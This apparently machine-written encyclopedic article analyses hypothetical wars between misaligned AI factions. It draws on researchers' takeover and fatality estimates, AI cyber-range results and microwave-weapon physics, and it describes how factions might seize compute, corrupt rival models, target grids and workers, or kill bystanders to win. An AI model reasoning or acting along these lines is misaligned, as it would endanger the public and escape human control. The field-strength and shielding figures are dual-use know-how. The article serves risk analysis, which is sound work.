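# Weapons that harm machines and humans unequally in wars between AI systems

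## What a war between AI systems would put at risk

A war between AI systems is a hypothetical conflict in which AI systems with incompatible goals use force against one another. It is studied as part of the wider literature on AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with what their developers intended, seize power from people. Most of that literature is about one AI against humanity. In a war between AI systems, each side would instead attack whatever keeps the other running, which today means data centers, power stations, chip factories and some robots, and most people would be bystanders.

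How many bystanders would die depends heavily on the weapon. Some weapons ruin electronics without hurting people nearby, and others kill people but leave electronics working. Bystander harm here means death, injury or deprivation among people who are not the target of an attack. It includes deprivation because a weapon that injures nobody directly can still shut off the water.

People disagree about whether AI systems would fight at all. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines conflict as any outcome in which some party could have done better without another doing worse. War is an extreme case, since both sides suffer destruction that a bargain would have spared them. AI systems might be good at reaching and keeping such bargains, because they could search through more possible settlements and monitor the agreements afterwards. But the paper also warns that handing decisions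 to AI agents could make conflicts start faster and spread wider. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the worry that AIs that cooperate better than humans do will collude at human expense.

### What a faction needs

An AI faction is one or more AI systems that share goals and act together against rivals. It could be a million copies of one model or several allied models. A model is stored as a large file of numbers, called its weights, which does nothing until chips load and run it. So a faction needs at least one intact copy of the weights and compute, meaning the chips and the sites that house them. Each site needs a steady electricity supply, and it needs working cooling because chips turn nearly all the power they draw into heat. Network links join the chips into one machine and connect the sites to each other and to whatever the faction controls in the physical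 world.

That much might get a faction through a short war, but in a longer one it would also depend on the industry that makes its chips. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, estimates that a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large models, lasts about five to seven years. Replacements come from a supply chain with only a few key players at each step, and engineers carry much of the know-how in their heads. The chip factories at the center of that chain need power and spare parts, and so do the power plants.

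In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR defined a self-sufficient AI population in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, as AI systems and physical infrastructure that would let the AIs keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. At first the AIs might grow by making their code more efficient and fitting more copies on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, they would need robots to mine high-purity quartz, make it into wafers and then chips, construct buildings and power sources for the chips, and do the repairs. AI systems cannot do this today. In a later post in the newsletter, Cotra observes that removing the people from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output by 100%.

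For now, AI systems also need a great many human workers. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Lee debate how long that will last. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AIs, and thinks AIs will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives this less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median is fifty years. He argues that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Even with heavy automation, someone would have to be at the mine in Chile to do the 1% of the job that the robot couldn't. Cotra adds that the number of workers needed matters a good deal for takeover, because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced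 people or willing defectors might be enough to sustain the AIs.

This dependence gives people some protection. AI Impacts concludes that an AI with long-term goals would be killing itself if it killed everyone today. A 2025 RAND study of extinction risk, as summarized by The Sociable, likewise counted the ability to operate without human maintainers among the things an AI would need in order to cause extinction. But the dependence is a much weaker restraint on killing only the other side's workers. A faction with its own engineers and line crews could gain by killing or scattering its rival's, which would make the staff of a power station targets.

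### What breaks a machine and what breaks a body

Weapons work through a fairly short list of effects, and most of those effects treat a server hall and a person very differently.

| Effect | On a machine | On a human body |
|---|---|---|
| Blast | Chips and boards tolerate pressure fairly well; falling walls, debris and severed pipes or cables stop the site | Bursts eardrums and lungs; debris and collapsing buildings kill many more |
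| Heat | Fire destroys boards and cabling; without cooling, chips slow down and shut off | Burns skin and airways; smoke suffocates; long exposure brings heatstroke |
| Ionizing radiation | Corrupts some data at once; lasting damage generally takes far more than would kill a person | Destroys dividing cells in marrow and gut; causes cancers years later |
| Strong electromagnetic fields | Induce currents that upset or burn out circuits, above all those attached to long cables | Little direct effect from a brief pulse; an intense beam at close range heats skin and tissue |
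| Pathogens | None, apart from the loss of staff | Infect, sicken and kill; many pass from person to person |
| Poisons | Mostly none, though corrosive gases eat at contacts and circuit boards | Attack nerves, lungs or blood; residues can keep people away |
| Loss of power | The machine stops when backup supplies run out, and usually restarts undamaged | No immediate injury for most people; then water pumps, hospitals, heating and refrigeration fail |
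| Loss of food and water | Food is irrelevant; many data centers need water for cooling, and fabs need a lot of it | Thirst kills in days, hunger over weeks or months |

A weapon that works through electromagnetic fields can be machine-selective, meaning that it disables equipment at levels that do little direct harm to people. A pathogen does nearly the opposite, harming people while leaving equipment largely intact. Blast and heat are less selective, because an attack that damages a building usually also injures the people inside. Loss of power injures almost no one immediately, but it harms people later, when the equipment that keeps a city's residents alive stops working.

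If an AI faction had stored its weights on three continents and one of its data centers burned down, it would lose speed and capacity but could carry on once chips elsewhere loaded the weights. A technician killed in the same fire could not be restored from a copy. A faction might therefore accept exchanges of fire that no human commander would, because it could survive the loss of a site.

Copying protects an AI system only up to a point, because its weights can't run without chips. A rival that cannot find every copy can still try to destroy or capture the places where a copy could run. That draws the fighting toward chip factories, networks and the power plants that supply people through the same grid.

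### Why a rival changes the sums

Much of the interest in this question goes back to a 2023 exchange between Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI wholly indifferent to people would end up killing them, because it could use the energy in the biosphere and because people who had built one superintelligence might build another that could threaten the first. Christiano replied in a comment that the argument needed numbers.

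Christiano guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Sparing people would mainly cause delay, because developing at full speed would wreck the human habitat, and he put that delay at more like a month than a year. A month's delay is negligible compared with everything an AI civilization might ever own, so even a tiny preference for leaving people alive would outweigh it. He still thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, at something like 50%, and he named conflict between powerful AI systems as the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

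AI society as a whole would gain almost nothing in the long run by developing a couple of days faster, but a faction at war with an equal could gain a much larger share of the total. To win, it may have to develop fast or seize resources from people. An AI that would gladly accept a month's delay if it had no rival cannot risk one when its rival isn't delaying.

The advantage of a few extra days of growth depends on the growth rate, which Christiano leaves open. Suppose two factions have equal industry and one pauses for three days while the other keeps growing. The paused faction ends up with about 48% of the combined total if industry doubles every month, and a third if it doubles every three days. The argument from speed therefore requires either extremely fast growth or a fight so close that two percentage points decide it. Seizing resources from people can help a faction even without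 fast growth, as long as people hold something worth taking.

In the thread under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares replied that he did not particularly expect drawn-out resource fights. He suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage, which would let it keep any such conflict short. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares how quickly the first power-seeking general AI gains power with how long the second takes to arrive. If the first gains power quickly relative to that gap, it can suppress the others and there is no war between peers. The essay concedes that this initial idea is too vague to yield probabilities.

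The gap between rivals may be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had one company dominating the American race in its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. At the start of 2026 the group saw several companies competing for the lead, so its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) has two rivals trailing the leader by a month. Whether a month is a small gap depends on how fast industry grows. Industry that doubles every three days doubles ten times in a month, so a month's head start becomes a lead of about a thousand to one. The growth that would make Christiano's few days decisive would therefore also tend to produce the short, one-sided contest that Soares expects, unless the rivals started almost level or kept setting each other back. A long war between peers seems more likely with slower growth, where the danger to people comes more from what the factions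 seize and destroy than from haste.

Peace between AI systems would not by itself make people safe. One commenter under Soares's post objected that he had assumed a single AI in charge of the world. Another replied that several AIs could agree to divide everything up and leave humanity out of the negotiation. A third pointed to the colonial powers, which fought one another constantly and still subjugated everyone else.

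### How many would die

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt expects about 50% of living people to die if misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, and puts the chance of literal extinction in that case at around 25%. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the figures are best read as one informed person's guesses. He gives no separate estimate for a war between AI factions.

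Greenblatt's breakdown by cause is more relevant here than his totals. One cause is industrial expansion, in which AIs build until the planet no longer supports people. Greenblatt thinks slight concern for humans could prevent this, because keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of long-run resources. He puts the chance that AIs have at least that much motivation, whether from their own preferences or because someone else would compensate them, at perhaps 85%. He gives about a 20% chance that this motivation would not be enough. After some adjustments, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

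Killing large numbers of people in a takeover fight might raise an AI's odds of winning, or of keeping power afterwards, and an AI that cares about humans only slightly will not accept a worse chance of victory to spare them. Greenblatt guesses that the fight kills around 25% of people in expectation, with a 5% chance of extinction, in futures where industrial expansion has not already killed everyone. He gives a smaller role to AIs that actively want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition.

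A war between factions weakens both halves of this reassurance. More of the deaths would come from fighting, where slight concern for people does little. On the industrial side, Greenblatt lists an exception close to Christiano's case, in which several AIs are in a massive industrial race, cannot coordinate, and would each have to give up a substantial fraction of their resources to spare people. Greenblatt also thinks that a larger number of rogue AIs makes mass killing more likely, since one of them may be in a position to benefit from it. A commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* doubted that the number matters, arguing that almost any AI short of total dominance would benefit from removing humanity. Greenblatt replied that control can build up slowly, and that killing people along the way would invite a stronger response. Sparing them may even help an AI keep human allies.

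Another commenter objected to the idea of slight concern, arguing that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy, and that a shopper who slightly likes apples but much prefers peaches may buy peaches every time. Greenblatt replied that he means concern an AI would give up some resources to act on, at the margin, when the choice comes up. It is unclear whether training produces that sort of concern. If it doesn't, his figure for industrial deaths is too low.

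John Clark Levin, responding to Greenblatt in 2026, thinks the outcome is more likely to be either very few deaths or extinction. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people, a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions, and only 8% for everything in between. Given a takeover, he expects around 89% of people to die. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and either they would win or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. Societies also tend to hold up under strain until their defenses fail, after which deaths jump, as happens in a pandemic when hospitals overflow. Killing about half of humanity would also mean landing in a narrow range, and he points to airliner accidents, where roughly half of those with any deaths kill everyone on board. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate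 as coolly as Greenblatt supposes, since AI systems that defy people today mostly do so in something like a lapse of reason.

Levin's argument is about a superintelligence and the humans who resist it, and part of it applies poorly to a war between factions. Two AIs fighting each other have less reason to exterminate bystanders, at least until one of them has won. The world's population is also not much like the passengers of one aircraft, because the death toll would vary with which regions were attacked and for how long. His point about sudden collapse still applies, because he counts electric grids and manufacturing supply chains among the defenses whose failure lets deaths rise suddenly, and a war over compute would probably strike both early.

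## Cyberattacks on an opponent's computers

A faction that wants its rival's data centers could try to break into them over a network before using force. A cyberattack uses software to control, damage or spy on someone else's computers. Against a rival AI, it could seize compute, corrupt or delete models, steal models, or break physical equipment through the computers that control it.

### What a break-in can achieve

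A cyberattack could seize a rival's compute by stopping its models and loading the attacker's own weights onto the same chips. No other class of weapon can do this. Missiles and microwave beams disable the chips. A pathogen could empty a data center of its staff and leave every chip working, but someone would still have to enter the building and take over. A cyberattack can transfer the hardware intact because chips run whatever programs their operating software loads, so the attacker only has to gain control of that software.

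The captured chips would still be in the rival's building, where a technician or a robot could unplug them, and whoever controls the power supply could shut them off. The capture would last only until the owner noticed it and could reach the site. To keep the hardware, an attacker would probably have to hold the building too.

Deleting a rival's model does little harm if one good copy survives. Wiping out a training run destroys whatever the model had learned since the last saved copy. Corrupting a model could do more harm, because a model with slightly altered weights might keep working, and its owner might overwrite the good backups with the altered file before noticing a problem. It is unclear whether an attacker could alter a large model precisely enough to make it worse at fighting without making the change obvious. The owner's main protection is to keep comparing the running copy with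 one stored offline.

Stealing a rival's model gives the thief knowledge but does not weaken the rival, whose own copy keeps running. The thief could study the model on its own chips, look for mistakes it makes reliably, and predict how it would respond to an offer or a threat. Using the stolen model for other tasks would be riskier, because it would presumably keep its original goals and might help the other side whenever it could.

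Cyberattacks can cause physical damage because industrial computers run the pumps, fans and breakers in power stations and data centers. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 of the plant's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, judged that Stuxnet could have caused the loss. Their assessment was preliminary, and these centrifuges often broke anyway, though not usually at that rate. According to The Christian Science Monitor, Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges installed at its peak in November 2009, so Iran lost a little over a tenth of them, and it continued to enrich uranium.

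### What limits a cyberattack

A faction with intact backups of its weights and software can recover from many cyberattacks by wiping the infected machines and restoring them. The attack then delays the faction only for the time this takes. A few days' delay may decide a very close fight, as it might in Christiano's argument about growth, but otherwise it is a small gain for a major attack.

Isolation makes a computer much harder to reach, but Stuxnet got into the control systems at Natanz even though they were kept off the internet. Isolation also hurts an AI faction by cutting the network links it depends on. An isolated copy of the weights is useful as a backup but can't fight.

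Many break-ins depend on software flaws, and a patch fixes a flaw for everyone who installs it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organizations to deal with flaws within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. An AI faction could probably do this more easily than most companies, since it wouldn't have to wait for staff to come in. But its rival could find new flaws just as fast, and it is hard to predict which side would gain the advantage.

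Operators will also notice an attack if it does enough damage. An earlier version of Stuxnet, apparently active by late 2007, could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying so many that the operators grew suspicious, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). The losses of 2009 and 2010 were big enough to show up in international inspectors' quarterly reports. So an attacker can do a little damage for a long time or a lot of damage roughly once. A faction that expected open war would have reason to save its best attacks and use them all at the start, probably together with missiles, because a rival is easier to hit during the three days it spends restoring its computers.

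### How good AI systems already are at it

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures their attack skill with cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to take over without help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

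Mythos Preview at first got stuck on a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished it within weeks. These ranges were weak targets because the models started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no penalty.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault ended one GPT-6 Astra run early.

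| Range | Model | Full takeovers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | AISI |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | Mathur |
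| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Mathur |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, a faction could attack thousands of networks at once and accept that most attempts would fail.

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no cloud services, no real users, and no security team, human or AI, to notice the intruder and respond. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error let the models begin closer to the protected systems than AISI intended. But AISI thinks bigger budgets or better supporting software could improve the results, which it called a "floor, not a ceiling", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports.

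The lack of a security team in the simulation is probably the largest gap in its evidence about a war between AI factions. A rival AI could watch its own network at all hours and cut off a machine as soon as it behaved oddly, and Zero Energy doesn't show how the Astra models would do against such a defense. It is better evidence about attacks on ordinary organizations, many of which have weaker security than the simulation did. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. Bystanders' computers may therefore be easier targets than the rival's, and a faction might attack them to get extra compute or to pressure the people who keep its rival running.

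Scores like these may not mean much outside the laboratory. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes the skeptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and no catastrophe followed its release. This is some evidence about publicly available models with safeguards, but weaker evidence about what a faction could do if it wanted to cause damage and had no safeguards.

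Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027, because AISI's tests suggest that open-weight models trail the leading ones by four to six months. A weaker faction, or a group of people, might then be able to carry out such attacks too.

### How bystanders come to harm

Malicious software harms people only indirectly. It can injure workers near a machine that fails, but otherwise it harms people when a service they need runs on the attacked computers or on others the attack reaches.

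The destructive program NotPetya struck Ukraine in June 2017 and spread by itself through company networks to offices around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, which took around ten days. Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser at the time, put the total damage at more than $10 billion, much of it to companies with no part in the conflict. NotPetya also hit Russian firms, including the oil company Rosneft.

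If an AI faction released software that spreads by itself, the software could infect the faction's own computers and those of bystanders, because the two factions and everyone else might well run much the same operating systems and cloud services. The risk to its own machines gives a faction a selfish reason to aim narrowly. That reason is weaker if the faction has already disconnected or patched its own computers, or if it is losing.

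Seizing compute can hurt bystanders even when the attack doesn't spread, because a data center that runs AI models may also run software for hospitals, banks and government offices. If the attacker wipes the machines to make room for its own weights, those customers lose service. The effect would be smaller at sites that only train and run AI.

Most outages of this kind are nuisances. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took some services offline after an attack in November 2026 but kept paying pensions and benefits as normal. The prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, though International Business Times UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that this was not a completed forensic finding. In another recent case, hackers attacked software that supermarkets across Europe use, and British meat suppliers said their fridges had warmed up overnight,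 according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). A few more such failures would make food scarce or unsafe.

The best measurements of deaths from cyberattacks come from ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, matched a database of attacks on American hospitals with claims to Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers people over 65. Hospitals treated 17–24% fewer patients in the first week of an attack, and patient numbers recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in the hospital when the attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34–38%.

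The study looked only at patients already in the hospital because a hospital under attack may turn away new patients, and those it still admits may be unusually sick. Neprash and colleagues also compared each hospital with others that were attacked at least five weeks later, which helps if hospitals that attract attackers differ from the rest. The percentages are relative increases in a small risk. Neprash told Connecticut Public (2023), when the study was still a working paper, that dying in a hospital remains really unlikely. If 3 in 100 patients would ordinarily have died, a rise of this size would bring the number to about 4 in 100.

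A cyberattack on one hospital can also strain others nearby. In 2021, a month-long ransomware attack on four hospitals brought more patients, longer waits and more stroke cases to two nearby emergency departments, according to a study that the American Hospital Association (2023) summarized. The association called this a "ransomware blast radius" in its comment on the study.

Cyberattacks in a war between AI factions could be worse than the attacks behind these figures. Ransomware has usually struck one hospital or hospital group at a time, and working hospitals nearby could take the ambulances. An attack on a cloud provider that serves hundreds of hospitals would leave fewer places to send those ambulances. But a hospital that loses only a remote service may keep more of its equipment running than one whose own computers are locked. Either hospital would probably be working again within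 weeks if the power stayed on. If an attack on control systems kept the grid down for weeks, deaths would spread well beyond hospital patients.

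## Microwave and laser weapons against electronics

A faction that can't break into a rival's computers over a network could try to disrupt them with a high-power microwave (HPM) weapon, which directs intense radio energy at electronics to upset or damage them. Software patches don't protect against it, and people standing beside the target may feel nothing. Its main weakness is its short range.

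### How microwaves get into a machine

Metal in the path of a radio wave picks up a voltage. Tatum (2019), in *High-Power Radio Frequency/Microwave (HPM) Directed-Energy Weapons (DEWs) and Their Effects*, calls a device's own antennas its "front doors". Its "back doors" are other parts that act as antennas, such as cables, seams and openings in the case. Ordinary jamming works only through front doors, and its effect ends when the jammer stops. A microwave weapon can also use the back doors, so it threatens machines that have no receiver, though this takes more power.

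The strength of a radio wave at its target is usually given in volts per meter (V/m). Radasky and Savage (2010), in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference (IEMI) and Its Impact on the U.S. Power Grid*, calculate that a field of 10,000 V/m can put about 10,000 volts on a cable in bad conditions. Computers run on signals of a few volts, so a few stray volts can scramble their logic, and tens of volts can permanently damage a circuit. The machine's own power supply can then put far more energy into the damaged circuit than the wave did.

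Tatum sorts the effects by how long the machine stays out of action. Simple interference ends within seconds of the beam moving away. A digital upset takes an operator minutes to clear, and corrupted memory takes a maintenance crew hours. Physical damage takes the most power to cause and days to repair, or much longer if the factories that make the replacement chips have stopped. An upset that forces a restart loses a server a few minutes' work but would probably crash a drone in flight.

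### The field strengths that stop machines and the limits for people

Radasky and Savage collected test results from several laboratories. The table lists them beside the exposure limit for the general public at 1 gigahertz (GHz), a frequency close to those mobile phones use. The limit comes from a table in *Geospatial mapping and 7-year temporal trends of electromagnetic field bands in Cyprus* (2026).

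| Field strength | What it marks |
|---|---|
| 10 V/m | Recommended tolerance for life-support equipment |
| 43 V/m | Public exposure limit at 1 GHz |
| 300 V/m | Newer PCs start to fail |
| 500 V/m | Serious upsets in modern electronics; car engines stop |
| 2,000 V/m | Upsets start, for extremely short pulses |
| 5,000 V/m | Damage starts, for the same pulses |
| 15,000–24,000 V/m | Permanent damage to car electronics |

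These tests predate today's AI servers, and it is unclear how the servers would perform in them. In a separate article, Radasky argues that modern processors may be easier to disrupt because they run fast and at low voltages. But some of the older PCs malfunctioned at 30 V/m, a tenth of what the newer ones withstood, so better cases or circuit design may matter more than speed and voltage.

Electronics respond to the peak voltage, which a pulse lasting a millionth of a second can deliver. The risk to people comes mainly from heating, which depends on total energy. *Protection of Workers Exposed to Radiofrequency Electromagnetic Fields* explains that the limit for whole-body exposure is therefore an average over 30 minutes. So although the public limit in the table is about a twelfth of the field that stops a car, this does not show that people are more fragile than machines.

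The power in a radio wave, in watts per square meter, is the square of the field strength divided by 377. A field of 500 V/m carries about 660 watts per square meter, while the public limit at 1 GHz is 5, averaged over half an hour. A person continuously exposed to that field would reach the limit in about 14 seconds. If the weapon instead transmits short pulses that add up to a thousandth of the time, half an hour in the beam amounts to 1.8 seconds of exposure, which is well within the limit, but each pulse could still crash a computer.

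A microwave weapon harms machines more than people because its pulses are short, and one that transmitted continuously would lose much of this advantage. The margin is thinner for lasting damage to electronics. At 15,000 V/m, a person reaches the exposure limit after about 15 milliseconds of transmission, which is still enough for 15,000 one-microsecond pulses.

Exceeding the limit does not necessarily cause injury, because the limits include a large safety margin. However, the international guidelines added separate limits in 2020 for exposures shorter than six minutes, so a weapon that meets the half-hour limit could still exceed a short-exposure limit. The US Government Accountability Office calls the long-term health effects of such weapons unclear in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2023).

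### Why the range is short

Radio energy spreads out as it travels. The power that reaches each square meter is S = PG/(4πR²), where P is the transmitter's power, G is how tightly the antenna concentrates it, and R is the distance. Doubling the distance cuts S to a quarter and the field strength to half.

*A Multi-physics Simulation Framework for High-power Microwave Counter-unmanned Aerial System Design* (2026) simulates a 25-kilowatt transmitter that produces an electric field of 495 V/m at 20 meters and 247 V/m at 40 meters. If the field keeps falling in inverse proportion to distance, it would be about 10 V/m at one kilometer.

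GAO says that microwave weapons can produce more than 100 megawatts. That is 4,000 times the power of the simulated transmitter, but the range is only about 63 times as long because it grows with the square root of power. With the same antenna, such a weapon could upset an unshielded computer about 1.3 kilometers away but burn out a car's electronics only within about 40 meters. These rough ranges assume a clear line of sight, and walls would shorten them.

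Published ranges against drones are also somewhat uncertain. *Performance Evaluation of High Power Microwave Systems Against UAVs* (2025) notes that there is no standardized public data on which pulses disable a common type of drone, so its model uses an adjustable threshold. Even with generous assumptions, a microwave weapon reaches at most a building or a group of drones. Only the pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere can cover a continent.

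### What shielding does to the advantage

A closed metal case keeps out most of a microwave weapon's field. But a computer's case needs openings for power, data and air, and each opening needs a filter or a mesh. Tatum puts the cost of protection at 1–15% of a system's total cost if designers include it from the start, and at 20–90% if it is added later. A faction that expected war could build protection into new data centers, but it would have to shield the controls for power and cooling as well as the servers.

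If the shielding weakens the field by a factor of 100, an attacker who wants 500 V/m at the circuits needs 50,000 V/m outside the case. That takes 10,000 times the power at the same distance, or the same power at a hundredth of the distance, which is about 13 meters instead of 1.3 kilometers. An attacker who can get that close could probably do more harm by cutting the cables.

Raising the power would also increase the danger to bystanders. A person standing outside the case at 50,000 V/m would reach the half-hour exposure limit after little more than a millisecond of transmission. Most neighboring buildings would have no shielding, so a beam strong enough to upset a hardened data center would affect a nearby clinic's equipment much more than the servers.

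### Tests, and who reports them

In October 2012, Boeing announced a successful test of CHAMP, a missile carrying a microwave weapon that it built for a US Air Force Research Laboratory project. CHAMP disabled seven targets before destroying itself over empty desert. A missile suits a short-range weapon because it can bring the transmitter close to one target after another. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strong the fields were or how many machines would have recovered after a restart. According to FAS's *Army Directed Energy Weapons, and More from CRS* (2018), the Congressional Research Service found that secrecy about most of the Pentagon's microwave programs made them difficult to examine.

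Since then, most public testing has been against small drones. THOR, an Air Force system about the size of a shipping container, is meant to defend bases. GAO reported in May 2023 that the system had completed two years of testing, but gave no results.

More evidence is available on Leonidas, made by the American company Epirus. The Army received its first prototype in 2023 (Judson, *Army gets first high-power microwave prototype to counter drone swarms*, 2023). Epirus later said an Army engineering test had confirmed that the system was effective against drones and swarms, according to Defense Daily. In June 2026, the Army fired a prototype based on Leonidas at 12 drones at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, and all fell (Scoles, *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms*, 2026). The defense secretary visited for the demonstration, so it was presumably as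 much a showcase as a trial. Gazzetta.gr's *Leonidas* describes another demonstration in which a single firing disabled 50 drones.

Epirus also claims that its technology works against electronics other than drones. That would matter more in a war over compute, but success against drones is a poor guide to success against other electronics. Drones fly in the open, have little room for heavy shielding, and can crash after one temporary malfunction.

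The Army has awarded Epirus more than $120 million for Leonidas since 2023, according to The Vanguard USA's *Epirus* (2026). Epirus's chief executive says the Army now wants mobile versions because the general in charge doubts that fixed ones suit the future force. The smaller mobile version has about a third of the large one's power and range. As of January 2026, the Pentagon was not known to have any directed-energy program of record (an established acquisition program), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). China has displayed similar truck-mounted weapons, one with a stated range of 3 kilometers against small drones, and Israel disclosed its own work on such weapons in December 2026, as Aviation Week's *Israel Goes Public On Rafael's High-Power Microwave Work* reports.

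There seems to be no publicly confirmed use of a microwave weapon in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. The New York Post reported that American forces had used lasers, but neither the US nor Israel confirmed it, according to Mint's *US deploys laser weapons in Operation Epic Fury against Iranian drones*. According to the Bulgarian article *Кораби с лазерни оръжия край Иран* (2026), the trade publication Laser Wars disputed part of the story because the laser was on a single destroyer based in Japan and the Post had apparently confused it with a weaker device that only dazzles sensors.

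### Is it really harmless to people?

The exposure limits cover the human body but not the electronics people depend on, which may be in the same beam. If a 500 V/m field stops a car's engine, the result is dangerous on a highway, though only a nuisance in a parking lot. Early antilock brakes in Germany malfunctioned when cars passed a radio transmitter, until engineers added a mesh screen.

Medical equipment is probably the greater worry. Radasky and Savage describe a 93-year-old heart attack patient who died in an ambulance because the monitor and defibrillator shut down whenever the crew used the radio. When they wrote, the recommended tolerance for life-support equipment was 10 V/m, and raising it to 30 was under discussion. The simulated 25-kilowatt transmitter produces 10 V/m at one kilometer. The 100-megawatt pulse would produce the same field at about 60 kilometers with nothing in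 the way.

A microwave beam can be too weak to disrupt its target and still exceed the level that makers of medical devices design for. This wouldn't necessarily make ventilators fail across a whole city, because hospital walls weaken the field, the curve of the Earth blocks it, and equipment that passes a test at 10 V/m may survive much more. A pacemaker's metal case and the surrounding tissue give it some protection, but its leads can pick up signals much as cables do.

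Radasky and Savage also blame a ship's radar for the 1967 fire on the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal. The fire killed 134 people and began when an aircraft accidentally launched a weapon. The usual explanation is a power surge in the aircraft. In both accounts, stray electrical energy set off the weapon.

Airliners are harder to upset than drones because they have metal skins and backup systems, but upsetting one would have much worse consequences. According to GAO, a wide beam affects everything in an area, friend or foe. An AI faction would have to keep its own robots out of the beam, and might find human allies useful because they could work where robots can't.

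A short attack on one isolated site would probably kill very few people directly. It could kill dozens if the beam crossed a busy road or a hospital ward, and more if it brought down an aircraft. A larger death toll would most likely require the power grid to fail. Radasky and Savage think the controls in substations, power plants and control centers are vulnerable, although a microwave weapon could attack only one place at a time.

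### Lasers and heat rays

A laser weapon damages equipment by burning it. Its narrow beam usually hits one target at a time, staying on a sensor, battery or fuel tank until that part fails. Fog, rain and smoke weaken the beam. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates that a laser of about 100 kilowatts could stop drones and rockets, and one of about 300 kilowatts could stop some cruise missiles. In March 2026, the Service reported that the US Army would no longer turn its 300-kilowatt laser into a formal program, according to Meta-Defense's *The US Army suspends the IFPC-HEL system* (2026).

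An AI faction would probably use lasers to defend its own data centers against drones and missiles rather than to attack enemy data centers, since burning a small hole in a building's wall does little to the computers inside. It might also use lasers to blind satellites. Lasers can blind people, including pilots and others hit by a reflected beam, and a 1995 treaty protocol bans laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness.

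Misidentification is also a risk. Scoles reports that in February 2026 a US border agency fired a laser near Fort Bliss, Texas, at what may have been a party balloon. The agency hadn't coordinated with the aviation authority, which closed the airspace around El Paso's airport. Two weeks later the US military used a laser to shoot down another object, which turned out to be the border agency's drone.

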